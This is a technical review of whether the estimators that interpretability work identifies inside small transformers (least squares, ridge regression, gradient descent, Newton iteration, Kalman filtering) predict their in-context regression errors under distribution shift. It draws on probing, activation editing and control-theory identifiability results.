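# Whether an Identified In-Context Algorithm Predicts Behavior Under Distribution Shift

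## In-context learning, estimators and the claim under test

In-context learning happens when a trained model adapts to a new task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. For example, a user can give a language model such as GPT-3 a couple of French words with their English translations, add one more French word, and get its translation back. The translated pairs are the context and the last word is the query. This is difficult to study in language models because their training sets are so vast that it is hard to tell whether a task is new to them. So researchers often train small transformers (the type of neural network behind today's language models) from scratch on numerical problems that statisticians solved long ago.

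On such problems, a trained transformer often predicts about as well as a textbook estimator, meaning a rule that turns data into an estimate of unknown parameters or of a hidden state. Some researchers go further and conclude that the network implements the estimator, running something like gradient descent or ridge regression each time it processes a context. If they are right, an engineer who knew which estimator a network implements could work out in advance when the network will fail, because statistics and control theory describe in detail when these estimators fail. But this only works if the network still matches the estimator when the data change.

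### The standard experiment

Most of the work follows a design from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* by Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022). To make one training sequence, draw a weight vector $w$ with $d$ entries from a standard Gaussian, draw inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$ from a standard Gaussian too, and compute the outputs $y_i = w \cdot x_i$. The transformer receives $x_1, y_1, \dots, x_k, y_k, x_{\text{query}}$ and must output $w \cdot x_{\text{query}}$. Every sequence has a fresh $w$, which the transformer never receives, so a good prediction has to come from the pairs. Training minimizes the squared error after every prefix of the sequence, from no examples up to $k$:

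$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\big(M_\theta(x_1,y_1,\dots,x_i,y_i,x_{i+1}) - w\cdot x_{i+1}\big)^2\right]$$

Here $M_\theta$ is the transformer and $\theta$ its weights. The main model in the 2022 experiments had $d = 20$, 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters. It trained for 500,000 steps with 64 new sequences per step, for a total of 32 million different weight vectors.

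Inside a transformer, each item of the sequence becomes a vector $h_i$ (256 numbers in this model), which a stack of layers updates. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part computes a score for each pair of positions $i$ and $j$ from an inner product of linear maps of $h_i$ and $h_j$, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one (the softmax), and uses these to form a weighted sum of linear maps of the $h_j$. Several attention "heads" do this in parallel with different maps. A small feed-forward network then processes each position on its own. Both parts add their result to $h_i$, so each position carries a running sum through the network, called the residual stream. Most of the evidence about internal computation comes from reading this stream. Hagiwara (2026) points out in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* that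 attention suits regression because it multiplies items of the context with one another, and a regression formula needs products of inputs with inputs and of inputs with outputs. The formula also needs division, which is harder to do with attention.

### The estimators

Stack the $k$ context inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the outputs in a vector $y$. Least squares picks the weights that minimize squared error on the context:

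$$\hat w = X^{+} y$$

where $X^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, equal to $(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top$ when the context determines $w$ uniquely. With fewer examples than dimensions, many weight vectors fit the context perfectly, and the formula returns the smallest of them. This is the projection of the true $w$ onto the directions that the inputs span. In the standard experiment a context of $k < d$ examples therefore leaves an expected error of $1 - k/d$, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1, and the error reaches zero at $k = d$.

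Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights:

$$\hat w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

If the entries of $w$ have variance $\tau^2$ and each output carries Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, then setting the penalty to $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$ gives the Bayesian answer, which has the lowest expected squared error of any method. As the noise goes to zero, ridge regression turns into least squares.

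Both formulas need the inverse of a matrix, and there are iterative ways to approach it. Gradient descent on the context loss starts from $w_0 = 0$ and repeats

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta X^\top (X w_t - y)$$

with a step size $\eta$. The number of steps it needs grows with the condition number of the problem, the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value. Newton iteration approximates the inverse itself. With $S = X^\top X$ and a starting guess $M_0 = \alpha S$ for some small $\alpha$, it computes

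$$M_j = 2M_{j-1} - M_{j-1} S M_{j-1}, \qquad \hat w_j = M_j X^\top y$$

When $S$ is invertible, $I - M_j S = (I - M_{j-1}S)^2$, so each Newton step squares the remaining error. In a direction where the starting guess leaves 90% of the error, five Newton steps leave $0.9^{32}$, or about 3%. Gradient descent that removes 10% of the error per step would need 32 steps to do the same. The number of Newton steps therefore grows only with the logarithm of the condition number. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) contrasts this property with gradient descent. The difference matters for a 12-layer network, which can perform only a limited number of steps.

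Control problems add time. In a linear state-space model a hidden state $s_t$ evolves and produces the observed outputs $y_t$:

$$s_{t+1} = A s_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad y_t = C s_t + \nu_t$$

where $A$ and $C$ are matrices and $\varepsilon_t$, $\nu_t$ are noise. The Kalman filter tracks the state by correcting its prediction each time a new output arrives:

$$\hat s_{t+1} = A\hat s_t + L_t\,(y_t - C\hat s_t)$$

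The gain matrix $L_t$ follows from $A$, $C$ and the noise covariances, and $C\hat s_{t+1}$ is the forecast of the next output. For Gaussian noise, no forecast has lower expected squared error. Balim, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Can Transformers Learn Optimal Filtering for Unknown Systems?*, trained a transformer on outputs from 20,000 random systems and tested it on new ones from the same distribution. After about 20 time steps, its forecasts were as good as a Kalman filter's, even though the filter had the true $A$ and $C$ and the transformer received only past outputs. The Kalman filter can therefore be at most part of what the transformer computes, because the transformer must also make up for not being given $A$ and $C$.

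### How close the match is

Garg and colleagues tested their transformer on new sequences from the training distribution. Its error was 0.02 with 20 examples, where least squares makes no error, and 0.0006 with 40. Nearest-neighbor prediction and a cruder regression rule did far worse. The team also checked whether memorization could explain this result. Even a model that picked the best of the 32 million training weight vectors for each test would have an expected error of about 0.22. When they trained another model on only 10,000 distinct weight vectors, its error was close to the main model's, although the best of those 10,000 would give an error of about 0.5. They also computed the gradient of the prediction with respect to the query, and it pointed almost exactly along $w$ (or along its projection, for short contexts), as it should for a linear rule with the right weights.

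That rules out lookup pretty convincingly. It's less clear what the model does instead, and Garg and colleagues inferred only that it had learned a method that works on sequences like those in its training. The match is also only approximate, so "implements least squares" doesn't mean that the model computes the solution exactly. Liu, Grogan and colleagues found in *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?* that transformers stop improving at a mean squared error of about $10^{-5}$, nine orders of magnitude worse than plain gradient descent, even when the context fully determines the answer.

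### Input shift, task shift and noise shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For regression, it helps to identify which part of the problem has changed.

Input shift changes the distribution of the $x_i$. An experimenter can rescale the inputs, stretch them along some directions, or confine them to a subspace. The query alone can also shift, for instance when it lies in a different region from all the context inputs. Task shift changes the distribution of $w$, or of $A$ and $C$ in a filtering problem, for example by making the weights three times larger than any in training. Noise shift changes the errors in the outputs, for example by adding noise at test time after noiseless training. Garg and colleagues classify added noise as a change to the function, which is reasonable, but the ridge formula gives a reason to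 treat it separately. Input shift alters $X^\top X$, which every estimator above recomputes from each context. A change in the size of the weights alters $\tau^2$, and noise shift alters $\sigma^2$. The context doesn't give either value directly, and both enter the formula only through $\lambda$, whose value a network may have learned during training.

So the claim that "the model implements ridge regression" is incomplete without saying where $\lambda$ comes from. In *Transformers as Statisticians*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on regression problems with noise of standard deviation 0.1, 0.5 or both. A network trained on one noise level was close to optimal at that level and clearly worse at the other. A network trained on both came close to the optimal ridge predictor for each, with no signal apart from the examples themselves. All of these networks look like ridge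 regression on their own training data, but predicting their errors under noise shift would take one formula for networks trained on a single noise level and another for networks trained on both.

A rival description of what a trained transformer does starts from the training data rather than from a particular algorithm. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) treats the network as an approximation to the Bayesian posterior prediction under its training prior, the distribution of tasks it trained on. The paper still proves some robustness to shift for a family of regression problems. But on this view the prior is part of the identified algorithm, so any forecast of failure has to include it.

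### Three strengths of "the model implements A"

People who say that a transformer implements some algorithm A can mean rather different things, and the evidence they need differs accordingly.

The weakest meaning is that the model and A give the same outputs on data like the training data. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, tested this for $d = 8$ by comparing the two sets of predictions on the same queries. This is stricter than comparing average errors, because two predictors can be equally accurate and still disagree on individual queries. The mean squared difference between their transformer and least squares, scaled by the dimension, stayed below 0.01 for almost any number of examples.

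A stronger claim is that A's intermediate quantities are readable inside the model. Akyürek and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to recover such quantities from the model's residual stream. The probes recovered $X^\top y$ from around layer 7 and the least-squares weights from around layer 12, which is the order in which the formula would produce them.

The strongest claim is that the model's weights provably compute A. This is easily confused with theorems about what transformers could compute. Bai and colleagues prove that there are transformer weights that implement least squares, ridge regression and several other methods. A theorem in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) shows that $k + 8$ layers are enough to implement $k$ steps of Newton iteration. These results show that the architecture can implement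 such methods, but not that training finds the weights that do so. According to *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025), it is also still unclear whether statements about simplified models carry over to standard transformers.

Hagiwara tries to close this gap in a very small case, regression on a single variable. He constructs weights for a two-layer network with linear attention (attention without the softmax), in which a normalization step performs the division that the formula requires. He also reports that a trained network uses this construction. The training was rather favorable to this outcome because it penalized large weights and used the least-squares prediction as its target instead of the true output. Even with the constructed weights, the normalization gives the right quotient only while the fitted slope times the query's distance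 from the average input is small compared with a large scale factor fixed in the weights.

### What a forecast of failure requires

A small example shows why agreement on training data can't support a forecast. Take the crude regression rule from the baselines of Garg and colleagues, which just averages products:

$$\hat w = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} y_i x_i = \frac{X^\top X}{k}\, w$$

For standard Gaussian inputs, $X^\top X / k$ approaches the identity matrix as the context grows, so the averaging rule converges to the correct $w$. Its expected error is $(d+1)/k$. With $d = 20$ and 40 examples, the error is about 0.5, large enough to distinguish the rule from least squares. With 21,000 examples it is 0.001, and someone relying on that evidence alone might mistake the rule for least squares. If we multiply all the context inputs by three and the outputs scale with them, least squares still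 returns $w$, but the averaging rule returns about $9w$.

The training loss for such long contexts would barely distinguish the two rules, since it only measures error on standard Gaussian inputs. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) describes in-context learners as learning algorithms that can themselves be solutions to an optimization problem over a distribution of prompts. That problem does not constrain how the learner handles prompts outside the distribution. Probing only on familiar contexts has a similar limit, because the least-squares weights may be readable there but wrong or unused elsewhere. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of 186 papers on language models and specialized architectures, makes the general point that a model can reproduce a system's outputs without its computation and match its accuracy without its robustness. Hill,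 Eyre and Creager (2025) flatly reject the least-squares reading of in-context regression in the title of their paper, *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*.

What the forecast needs can be put in one line. Suppose that for every context and query $P$ in some set, the model's prediction $M(P)$ lies within $\epsilon$ of the estimator's prediction $A(P)$. Then, for a true answer $y^*$,

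$$|A(P) - y^*| - \epsilon \;\le\; |M(P) - y^*| \;\le\; |A(P) - y^*| + \epsilon$$

If the estimator's error is large compared with $\epsilon$, the model must fail too, and if the estimator's error is small, the model must do nearly as well. When the set contains only contexts like those in training, the inequality is true but useless for forecasting behavior under shift. It becomes useful when the set includes the shifted contexts. The difficulty is showing that the model and the estimator agree on those contexts, which requires separate evidence, either from the weights or from tests outside the training distribution.

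The question is whether a trained transformer's error under distribution shift matches the error that theory gives for the estimator interpretability work has identified in it. In one such shift, the inputs vary too little to determine the weights. The two errors could differ in either direction. The transformer might fail on contexts that least squares handles well because the inputs are unlike those in training, or it might succeed where the estimator fails because it learned information in training that the context lacks.

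## Finding out which algorithm a model implements

Researchers must identify which estimator a transformer implements before they can use that estimator to predict the transformer's failures. The crudest method is to compare their outputs. The most demanding is to edit the transformer's internal activations and check that its prediction changes as the estimator's would. Most of the well-known identifications date from 2022 and 2023, and later work has mostly complicated them.

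### Comparing outputs and extracting weights

The simplest method is to give the same contexts and queries to the transformer and to several textbook estimators, then pick the estimator whose predictions are closest to the transformer's. Akyürek and colleagues used this method and found that least squares fit best on noiseless problems. When they trained on noisy outputs, ridge regression fit best. For every combination of noise variance $\sigma^2$ and weight variance $\tau^2$ that they tried, the best-fitting penalty was the Bayesian one, $\sigma^2/\tau^2$.

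The best-matching algorithm also depended on the network's depth. On noiseless data, a one-layer transformer came closest to a single step of gradient descent (though not very close), networks of two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and networks of eight or more layers matched least squares. Ridge regression isn't optimal for noiseless data, so the shallower networks presumably implemented something like it because they couldn't compute anything better. The claim that transformers implement least squares therefore applies only to particular trained networks.

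A more informative version of the method recovers the weight vector that the model behaves as if it had. Fix one context, send the model many different queries $\tilde x_1, \dots, \tilde x_T$, collect its predictions in a vector $\tilde y$, and regress them on the queries:

$$\tilde w = (\tilde X^\top \tilde X)^{-1}\tilde X^\top \tilde y$$

The resulting $\tilde w$ can be compared with the estimator's $\hat w$ one direction at a time, which is useful for forecasting because estimators usually fail in some directions before others. The formula returns a weight vector even when the model's predictions aren't linear in the query. In that case $\tilde w$ is only the best linear approximation over the chosen queries, and other queries would give a different one, so it's worth checking how well $\tilde w$ reproduces the predictions before relying on it.

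Some newer models make this step unnecessary. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) studies networks that must output the weight vector itself instead of a prediction for a query. The networks first produce a chain of intermediate estimates, which researchers can compare directly with the steps of an algorithm. On the same task, *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (2026) reports that a single layer of linear attention learns the heavy-ball method, a faster form of gradient descent in which each step also includes part of the previous step.

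A model that performs like an estimator on ordinary problems may not share its weaknesses. Liang, Balasubramanian and Lai (2025), in *Transformers Handle Endogeneity in In-Context Linear Regression*, trained transformers on problems where the noise in the output is correlated with the inputs, which biases least squares. The standard remedy, two-stage least squares, first regresses the inputs on instruments, which are variables that affect the inputs but are unrelated to the noise, and then regresses the outputs on the fitted inputs. The transformer performed as well as this estimator on standard problems. It also handled problems where the instruments had only a weak effect on the inputs or were too few to determine the coefficients. Both cases are hard for the estimator, and the error bound that Liang and colleagues prove for it grows as the instruments get weaker. A forecast based on that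 bound would have been too pessimistic about the transformer.

### Estimators that agree until the inputs change

Output matching has a more basic problem, which is that several estimators give almost the same answers on the usual training data. Suppose $d = 20$ and the context holds 2,000 noiseless examples with standard Gaussian inputs. Such inputs are isotropic, meaning that they vary equally in every direction, so the eigenvalues of $X^\top X$ all lie fairly close to 2,000 (roughly between 1,620 and 2,420). In a direction with eigenvalue $s$, the estimators recover the following shares of the true weight:

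$$\text{least squares: } 1 \qquad \text{ridge: } \frac{s}{s+\lambda} \qquad t \text{ gradient steps: } 1-(1-\eta s)^t$$

With $\lambda = 1$, ridge regression recovers more than 99.9% of the weight in every direction. Twenty gradient steps with $\eta = 1/2020$ recover practically all of it. The squared differences between the three estimators are below one millionth, while Akyürek and colleagues counted differences below 0.01 as close agreement. No realistic comparison of outputs could therefore identify which of the three a transformer implements.

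Now shrink the context inputs to a fortieth of their size along one direction. The eigenvalue there falls to about 1.25, and the estimators come apart:

| Estimator | Weight recovered, isotropic context (worst direction) | Weight recovered along the shrunken direction |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 100% | 100% |
| Ridge regression, $\lambda = 1$ | 99.94% | 56% |
| 20 gradient steps | about 100% | 1.2% |

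Queries of normal size in the shrunken direction would reveal the difference immediately. If the queries shrink too, the difference almost disappears from the predictions again, because the query multiplies every error in the weights by one fortieth.

Shorter contexts help somewhat. With 40 examples, the eigenvalues range from about 3 to 116, and ridge regression with $\lambda = 1$ loses more than a fifth of the weight in the weakest direction. Contexts with fewer examples than dimensions help less than one might expect. Akyürek and colleagues found that their transformer followed the smallest-norm solution in such contexts, as least squares does. But gradient descent run from zero to convergence also reaches that solution, and ridge regression approaches it as its penalty goes to zero.

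The same ambiguity appears in a two-layer network that Hagiwara trained for regression on one variable. In its best run, the network differed from the least-squares answer by a mean squared error of 0.000058, and four steps of gradient descent with a well-chosen step size differed from it by 0.000061. Least squares divides by $V$, the variance of the context inputs, which was usually within about 0.4 of 1 in these data. Each gradient step with that step size multiplies the remaining error in the slope by roughly $1 - V$, so four steps leave $(1-V)^4$ of it, which is small when $V$ is near 1. If the inputs were three times larger, $V$ would be about 9 and the four steps would multiply the error by about 4,000, while actual division would still give the right slope. The two descriptions therefore fit about equally well on the training distribution but predict very different behavior on rescaled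 inputs.

### What a probe can establish

Looking inside the network should help to choose between such descriptions. Akyürek and colleagues ran their probes for $X^\top y$ and the least-squares weights on a transformer trained on four-dimensional problems, using a separate probe for each layer and each number of examples. Each probe learned which positions in the sequence to read from. With up to four examples, the probes read mainly from the position of the latest output, where a running computation would store its result. With more examples, they read about equally from all the outputs after the fourth.

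Two checks make the success of these probes more convincing. The probes did badly on the input layer, so they couldn't easily read the targets from the raw data. They also recovered $X^\top y$ much less well from a control network that had nothing to learn from the context, because all its training sequences had the same weight vector. However, probes with a hidden layer did better than linear ones. Akyürek and colleagues take this to mean that the network encodes the quantities nonlinearly, unlike the constructions in their proofs. A more flexible probe is also harder to interpret, because it can do part of the computation itself.

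A successful probe shows that a quantity is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it to make its prediction. The network might compute the quantity as a by-product, or it might represent something else correlated with it. In this setting, some of that correlation comes from the data. For isotropic inputs, the averaging rule $X^\top y / k$ is fairly close to $w$, with a relative squared error of about 12% for 40 examples in four dimensions. A probe for $w$ will therefore partly succeed on a network that represents only $X^\top y$.

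Forecasting a model's failures also requires knowing how it computes $\hat w$, since division, a ridge penalty and a fixed number of gradient steps fail on different inputs. Finding $\hat w$ somewhere inside a model that predicts $\hat w \cdot x_{\text{query}}$ accurately is unsurprising and doesn't show which method the model used.

### Following the estimate from layer to layer

An iterative algorithm produces a series of estimates before its final answer, and a model is less likely to match those estimates by accident than to match the answer. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues used this to test whether a 12-layer transformer trained on the standard experiment more closely matches gradient descent or Newton iteration. For each layer, they retrained only the final readout to predict from that layer's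 activations. They then found the number of Newton or gradient steps whose errors had the highest cosine similarity to the layer's errors on the same examples.

Between layers 3 and 9, each layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. The number of gradient steps needed to match the model grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. This is strong evidence against the explanation, popular at the time, that each layer performs one plain gradient step.

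The team also ran the experiment on badly conditioned inputs. Half the eigenvalues of the input covariance were 100 and half were 1, with new random directions for every sequence. The transformer's final predictions still matched those of about 21 Newton iterations, as they had for isotropic inputs, while gradient descent needed 2,000 steps to converge. But this transformer had also trained on badly conditioned inputs, so the result is better evidence of what such networks can learn than of how they respond to a shift.

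It's less clear that the network runs Newton iteration in particular. BFGS, which builds up its own approximation to the inverse from successive gradients, also kept pace with the layers. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method, meaning one that uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. Another reason for caution is that the trained network doesn't use the weights constructed in their theorem. Those weights need $k + 8$ layers to run $k$ iterations, so 12 layers would allow only four, but the trained network matched 21.

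The matching procedure also makes it fairly easy to find a match. Some number of steps always matches best, even if none matches well. Cosine similarity ignores size, so two predictors would match perfectly even if one's errors were half as large as the other's in every position. A retrained readout is a kind of probe, so it could recover intermediate estimates that the later layers don't use.

### Comparing the trained weights with a theory

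A more direct approach is to work out what a network's weights should look like if it runs a given algorithm, and then inspect them. For time series, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, did this with transformers that predict the next state of a random linear system. Their hypothesis was that the network fits the system's matrix by regularized least squares as the sequence arrives. ("Mesa-optimization" is the term for an optimization process that a network acquires through training.)

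Regression needs pairs of inputs and outputs, which in a time series are consecutive states at neighboring positions. So the theory predicts that an early layer will copy the previous state next to the current one. The trained networks did this. A linear probe could recover the previous state almost perfectly from the first layer's output, and that layer attended to the current and previous positions regardless of the data. When the network received only part of the system's state, the probes could recover outputs from further back. This also fits the theory, since least squares then needs several past outputs to make up for the hidden part.

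The match was clearest in the smallest networks. A single layer of linear attention, given the pairs directly, learned weights that perform one step of gradient descent almost exactly. Theorists have since derived the trained weights for some models of this kind. Six-layer networks of linear attention were also so structured that a formula with 16 parameters per attention head, instead of the original 3,200, described them almost without loss. But von Oswald and colleagues found this formula hard to interpret as an algorithm, so they could not name the estimator these networks implement.

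They used probes again for that. Based on theory, they looked for the next state and the preconditioned state $(SS^\top + I/\lambda)^{-1}s_t$, where the columns of $S$ are the past states. The preconditioned state is informative because it includes the matrix inverse that separates least squares from plain gradient descent. Both became easier to decode with depth and with longer contexts, which suggests that the network improves the conditioning of the problem while it reduces the error. In full transformers with softmax attention, the errors of three-layer and seven-layer networks fell with context length almost exactly like those of three and seven steps of the proposed algorithm. Curve fitting doesn't explain the match, because the team tuned the algorithm's settings for accuracy and not for similarity to the network.

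Von Oswald and colleagues also gave the trained networks a task that wasn't in their training data, ordinary regression with inputs and outputs arriving as alternating tokens. The error rose at first, then fell as examples accumulated, but it settled above the optimum. The copying layer explains both the initial rise and the remaining error. It pairs every token with the one before it, so along with the correct pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ it creates $n-1$ false ones that treat $y_i$ as the input and $x_{i+1}$ as the output. Least squares on the same mixture of pairs produces a similar error curve. This explanation came after the observation, but someone could have predicted the failure in advance if they had known about the copying layer and not just that the network does least squares.

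If Hagiwara's results are typical, such a finding does not extend very far to other networks. In his construction for least squares in closed form, the network divides by $V$ in its second normalization step, so the standard deviation in that step should rise and fall with $V$ from one context to the next. Hagiwara trained the network ten times, with new data and new starting weights each time, and correlated the reciprocals of the two quantities. The correlation was above 0.9 in only two runs. One of these was the most accurate of the ten, but the other had a slightly larger error (0.000109) than a run with a correlation of only 0.35 (0.000095).

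Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, found the same thing with an earlier version of the network. Two of ten runs showed the expected signature, and the most accurate run wasn't one of them. He infers that the architecture can compute the answer another way. So the ten networks don't all use the same mechanism, even though they share a design and the same kind of training data, and a forecast based on the algorithm identified in one may be wrong for another.

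### Editing the activations

To find out whether a network uses a quantity, one has to change the quantity and see what happens to the output. Suppose a probe finds the estimated weights $\hat w_A$ in the activations for context A and $\hat w_B$ in those for context B. An experimenter can replace that component in A with the one from B, leave the rest of A's activations alone, and let the remaining layers run. If the prediction depends on this component in the way that the estimator says, it should change by

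$$(\hat w_B - \hat w_A)\cdot x_{\text{query}}$$

This test is demanding because the change must have a specified size for every query. An edit that only made the prediction worse would be much weaker evidence, since almost any damage to a network can do that.

A simpler edit is to delete one component of the activations. Given a unit vector $u$ from a probe, the experimenter replaces each activation $h$ with $h - (u\cdot h)u$. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026) uses this edit on transformers processing formal languages that a program can recognize by counting symbols. The experimenters also delete random directions to measure how much harm deletion does in general. They pass the edited activations straight to the output layer without rerunning the rest of the network, so the edit can show that the output layer relies on a direction,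 but not whether the later layers compute with it.

In his earlier regression network, Hagiwara similarly set all the output weights except the largest to zero. The predictions stayed close to the least-squares line, so most of the answer comes through the one cell with that weight. They still differed from the full network's predictions, and he concludes that other cells help correct the approximation.

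An edit that mixes activations from two contexts may produce activations unlike any the later layers received in training, and removing one copy of a quantity may have no effect if the network holds another. A more serious problem for forecasting is that the same network may work differently on different contexts. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on finite sets of tasks, including noisy six-dimensional regression. On tasks from the training set, the activations were approximately a weighted mixture of learned directions, one for each task, and the weights tracked the Bayesian probability of each task given the context. On new tasks, networks trained on a sufficient variety of tasks could instead use statistics of the context, such as the ridge solution. They represented these statistics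 in a part of the activation space nearly perpendicular to the one containing the learned task directions.

Editing the first set of directions could thus correctly show that the network retrieves known tasks, but it would provide little evidence about how the network handles tasks it wasn't trained on. Testing that requires running the edits on shifted contexts too.

### Pretrained language models

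Nearly all the results above come from networks trained on the same kind of problem they were later tested on. Language models acquire in-context learning as a side effect of predicting text, and there is much less evidence about which algorithms they use.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, tested the claim that giving a language model examples in its context is equivalent to fine-tuning it on them with gradient descent. They compared the two methods in LLaMA-7B on ordinary language tasks. The methods changed the model's output distribution differently, and how they compared varied with the dataset and the number of examples. They also put eight examples from a news classification task in ten different orders. The order affected in-context learning, but it can't affect gradient descent on the whole set, which averages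 over the examples.

Shen and colleagues also objected to the theoretical constructions. One well-known construction of a gradient step needs query and key matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero, far more than in LLaMA. It also fixes the step size in the weights, although the step size should change with the number of examples. They conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis.

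The argument from order rules out least squares, and any other rule that ignores order, only as an exact description. The small regression transformers may also depend on order, because each position can attend only to earlier ones, yet they approximate least squares closely. The comparison with fine-tuning concerns a different algorithm from the ones in this section. Fine-tuning adjusts the language model's own weights, whereas under the regression hypothesis the network fits a small linear model in its activations. LLaMA could therefore fail to match fine-tuning and still do something like regression when it gets numerical examples.

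Checking that would mean giving a pretrained model numerical regression problems. Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026), in *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*, describe such a test for TinyLlama-1.1B, a small open language model, comparing its mean squared error on random linear problems with the errors of one gradient step and of a preconditioned version. But they report no result for TinyLlama, and their findings on pretrained models cover only classification, with GPT-4o-mini and a Gemini model. Even a match in average error would not have identified the algorithm.

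## Deriving where an estimator should fail

If the identification is right and a transformer computes least squares, or a few steps of gradient descent, the next step is to derive which contexts should make it fail. Control engineers have already done much of this work. An adaptive controller has to estimate a model of a machine from whatever data the machine produces, and a bad estimate can make the machine unstable.

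Their theory distinguishes data that lack the answer from data that contain it but on which a particular estimator still fails. In the first case, every method without outside information fails, so a transformer's failure reveals little about which algorithm it runs, while a failure in the second case is much better evidence.

### Whether the data contain the answer

Identifiability is the question of whether data could determine the unknown parameters uniquely, whatever method one uses. Ulusarslan, Kilbertus and Schneider (2026), in *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments*, study it for linear systems with a control input $u_t$. They work mainly in continuous time, but the results carry over to the discrete form

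$$s_{t+1} = A s_t + B u_t$$

where the experimenter observes the state $s_t$ exactly. Take every pair of matrices $(A, B)$ that would have produced the observed trajectory. If there is only one such pair, the experiment identifies the system. If several pairs would still remain after every input that the experimenter could have applied from the same starting state, the system lacks structural identifiability, and a better input won't help.

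The limit depends on which states the system can reach. These are combinations of the starting state, the columns of $B$, and the vectors produced by repeatedly multiplying them by $A$. Ulusarslan and colleagues call the set of these combinations the visible subspace. They prove that all systems consistent with a sufficiently varied experiment agree on $B$ and on how $A$ acts inside the visible subspace, but can differ arbitrarily in how $A$ acts outside it. With $n$ state variables and a visible subspace of dimension $v$, this leaves $n(n-v)$ degrees of freedom in $A$ undetermined. For example, if a three-variable system never leaves a plane during the experiment, three of the nine degrees of freedom in $A$ are undetermined. An identification algorithm will still return a matrix, often with no sign that others fit equally well.

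Even when a system is identifiable in principle, the data may vary too little to identify it. Persistent excitation is the condition that rules this out. Goel, Bruce and Bernstein (2020), in *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting*, define it through the Gram matrix, the sum of outer products of the inputs. A sequence $x_0, x_1, \dots$ is persistently exciting if there are a window length $N$ and positive constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ such that, for every starting point $j$,

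$$\alpha I \;\preceq\; \sum_{i=j}^{j+N} x_i x_i^\top \;\preceq\; \beta I$$

This means that all eigenvalues of the Gram matrix over any window of that length lie between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The lower bound matters more, because it guarantees that the inputs in each window cover every direction with some minimum strength.

In a dynamical system, the vectors that least squares regresses on (the regressors) consist of past inputs and outputs, so an experimenter can't choose them directly. There is a related test that uses only the control input. Write its $T$ values into a Hankel matrix, in which each row repeats the one above it with a shift of one step:

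$$H_r(u) = \begin{pmatrix} u_1 & u_2 & \cdots & u_{T-r+1} \\ u_2 & u_3 & \cdots & u_{T-r+2} \\ \vdots & & & \vdots \\ u_r & u_{r+1} & \cdots & u_T \end{pmatrix}$$

The input is persistently exciting of order $r$ if the $r$ rows are linearly independent. A constant input makes all the rows identical, so it only reaches order 1. A sine wave reaches order 2, because every shifted copy is a combination of one sine and one cosine, and each additional frequency raises the order by 2. Ulusarslan and colleagues show that order $v+1$ is enough to learn everything about the visible subspace from a single experiment.

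Oveissi and Goel (2026), in *Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation Without Loss of Parameter Convergence*, give an example of too little excitation. They drive a third-order system with two sine waves and estimate its six coefficients from the inputs and outputs. Two frequencies can span only four of the six regressor directions, so the error in the coefficients levels off instead of going to zero. Adding random noise to the input fixes this.

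A transformer's context is finite, so a condition on every window of an infinite sequence doesn't apply to it literally. The useful quantity is the smallest eigenvalue of $X^\top X$ for the context the model receives. This eigenvalue is zero whenever $k < d$ or the inputs have no component in some direction.

Prior knowledge can reduce the excitation a learner needs. Chatzikiriakos, Jamieson and Iannelli (2025), in *High Effort, Low Gain*, consider a learner who knows that the true system is on a finite list. The inputs then only need to separate the true system from the other candidates. In one example, the two candidates differ in a single entry of $A$, which is 0.1 in one and 0.2 in the other, and share any number of other components. An input that excites only the uncertain part is enough, although it violates the usual condition on the Gram matrix. A transformer trained on a narrow range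 of tasks may have similar prior knowledge, and could then succeed on contexts too uninformative for least squares.

### How large the error is

If the context determines $w$ and the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of the inputs, with variance $\sigma^2$, least squares makes the error

$$\hat w - w = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top \varepsilon, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\|\hat w - w\|^2 = \sigma^2\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{1}{s_i}$$

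where the $s_i$ are the eigenvalues of $X^\top X$. The smallest eigenvalue usually dominates the sum. If an experimenter shrinks the inputs to a fortieth of their size along one direction, the variance of the estimated weight in that direction rises 1,600-fold. The expected squared error for a particular query is $\sigma^2 x_{\text{query}}^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_{\text{query}}$, so the same context can be good enough for one query and hopeless for another.

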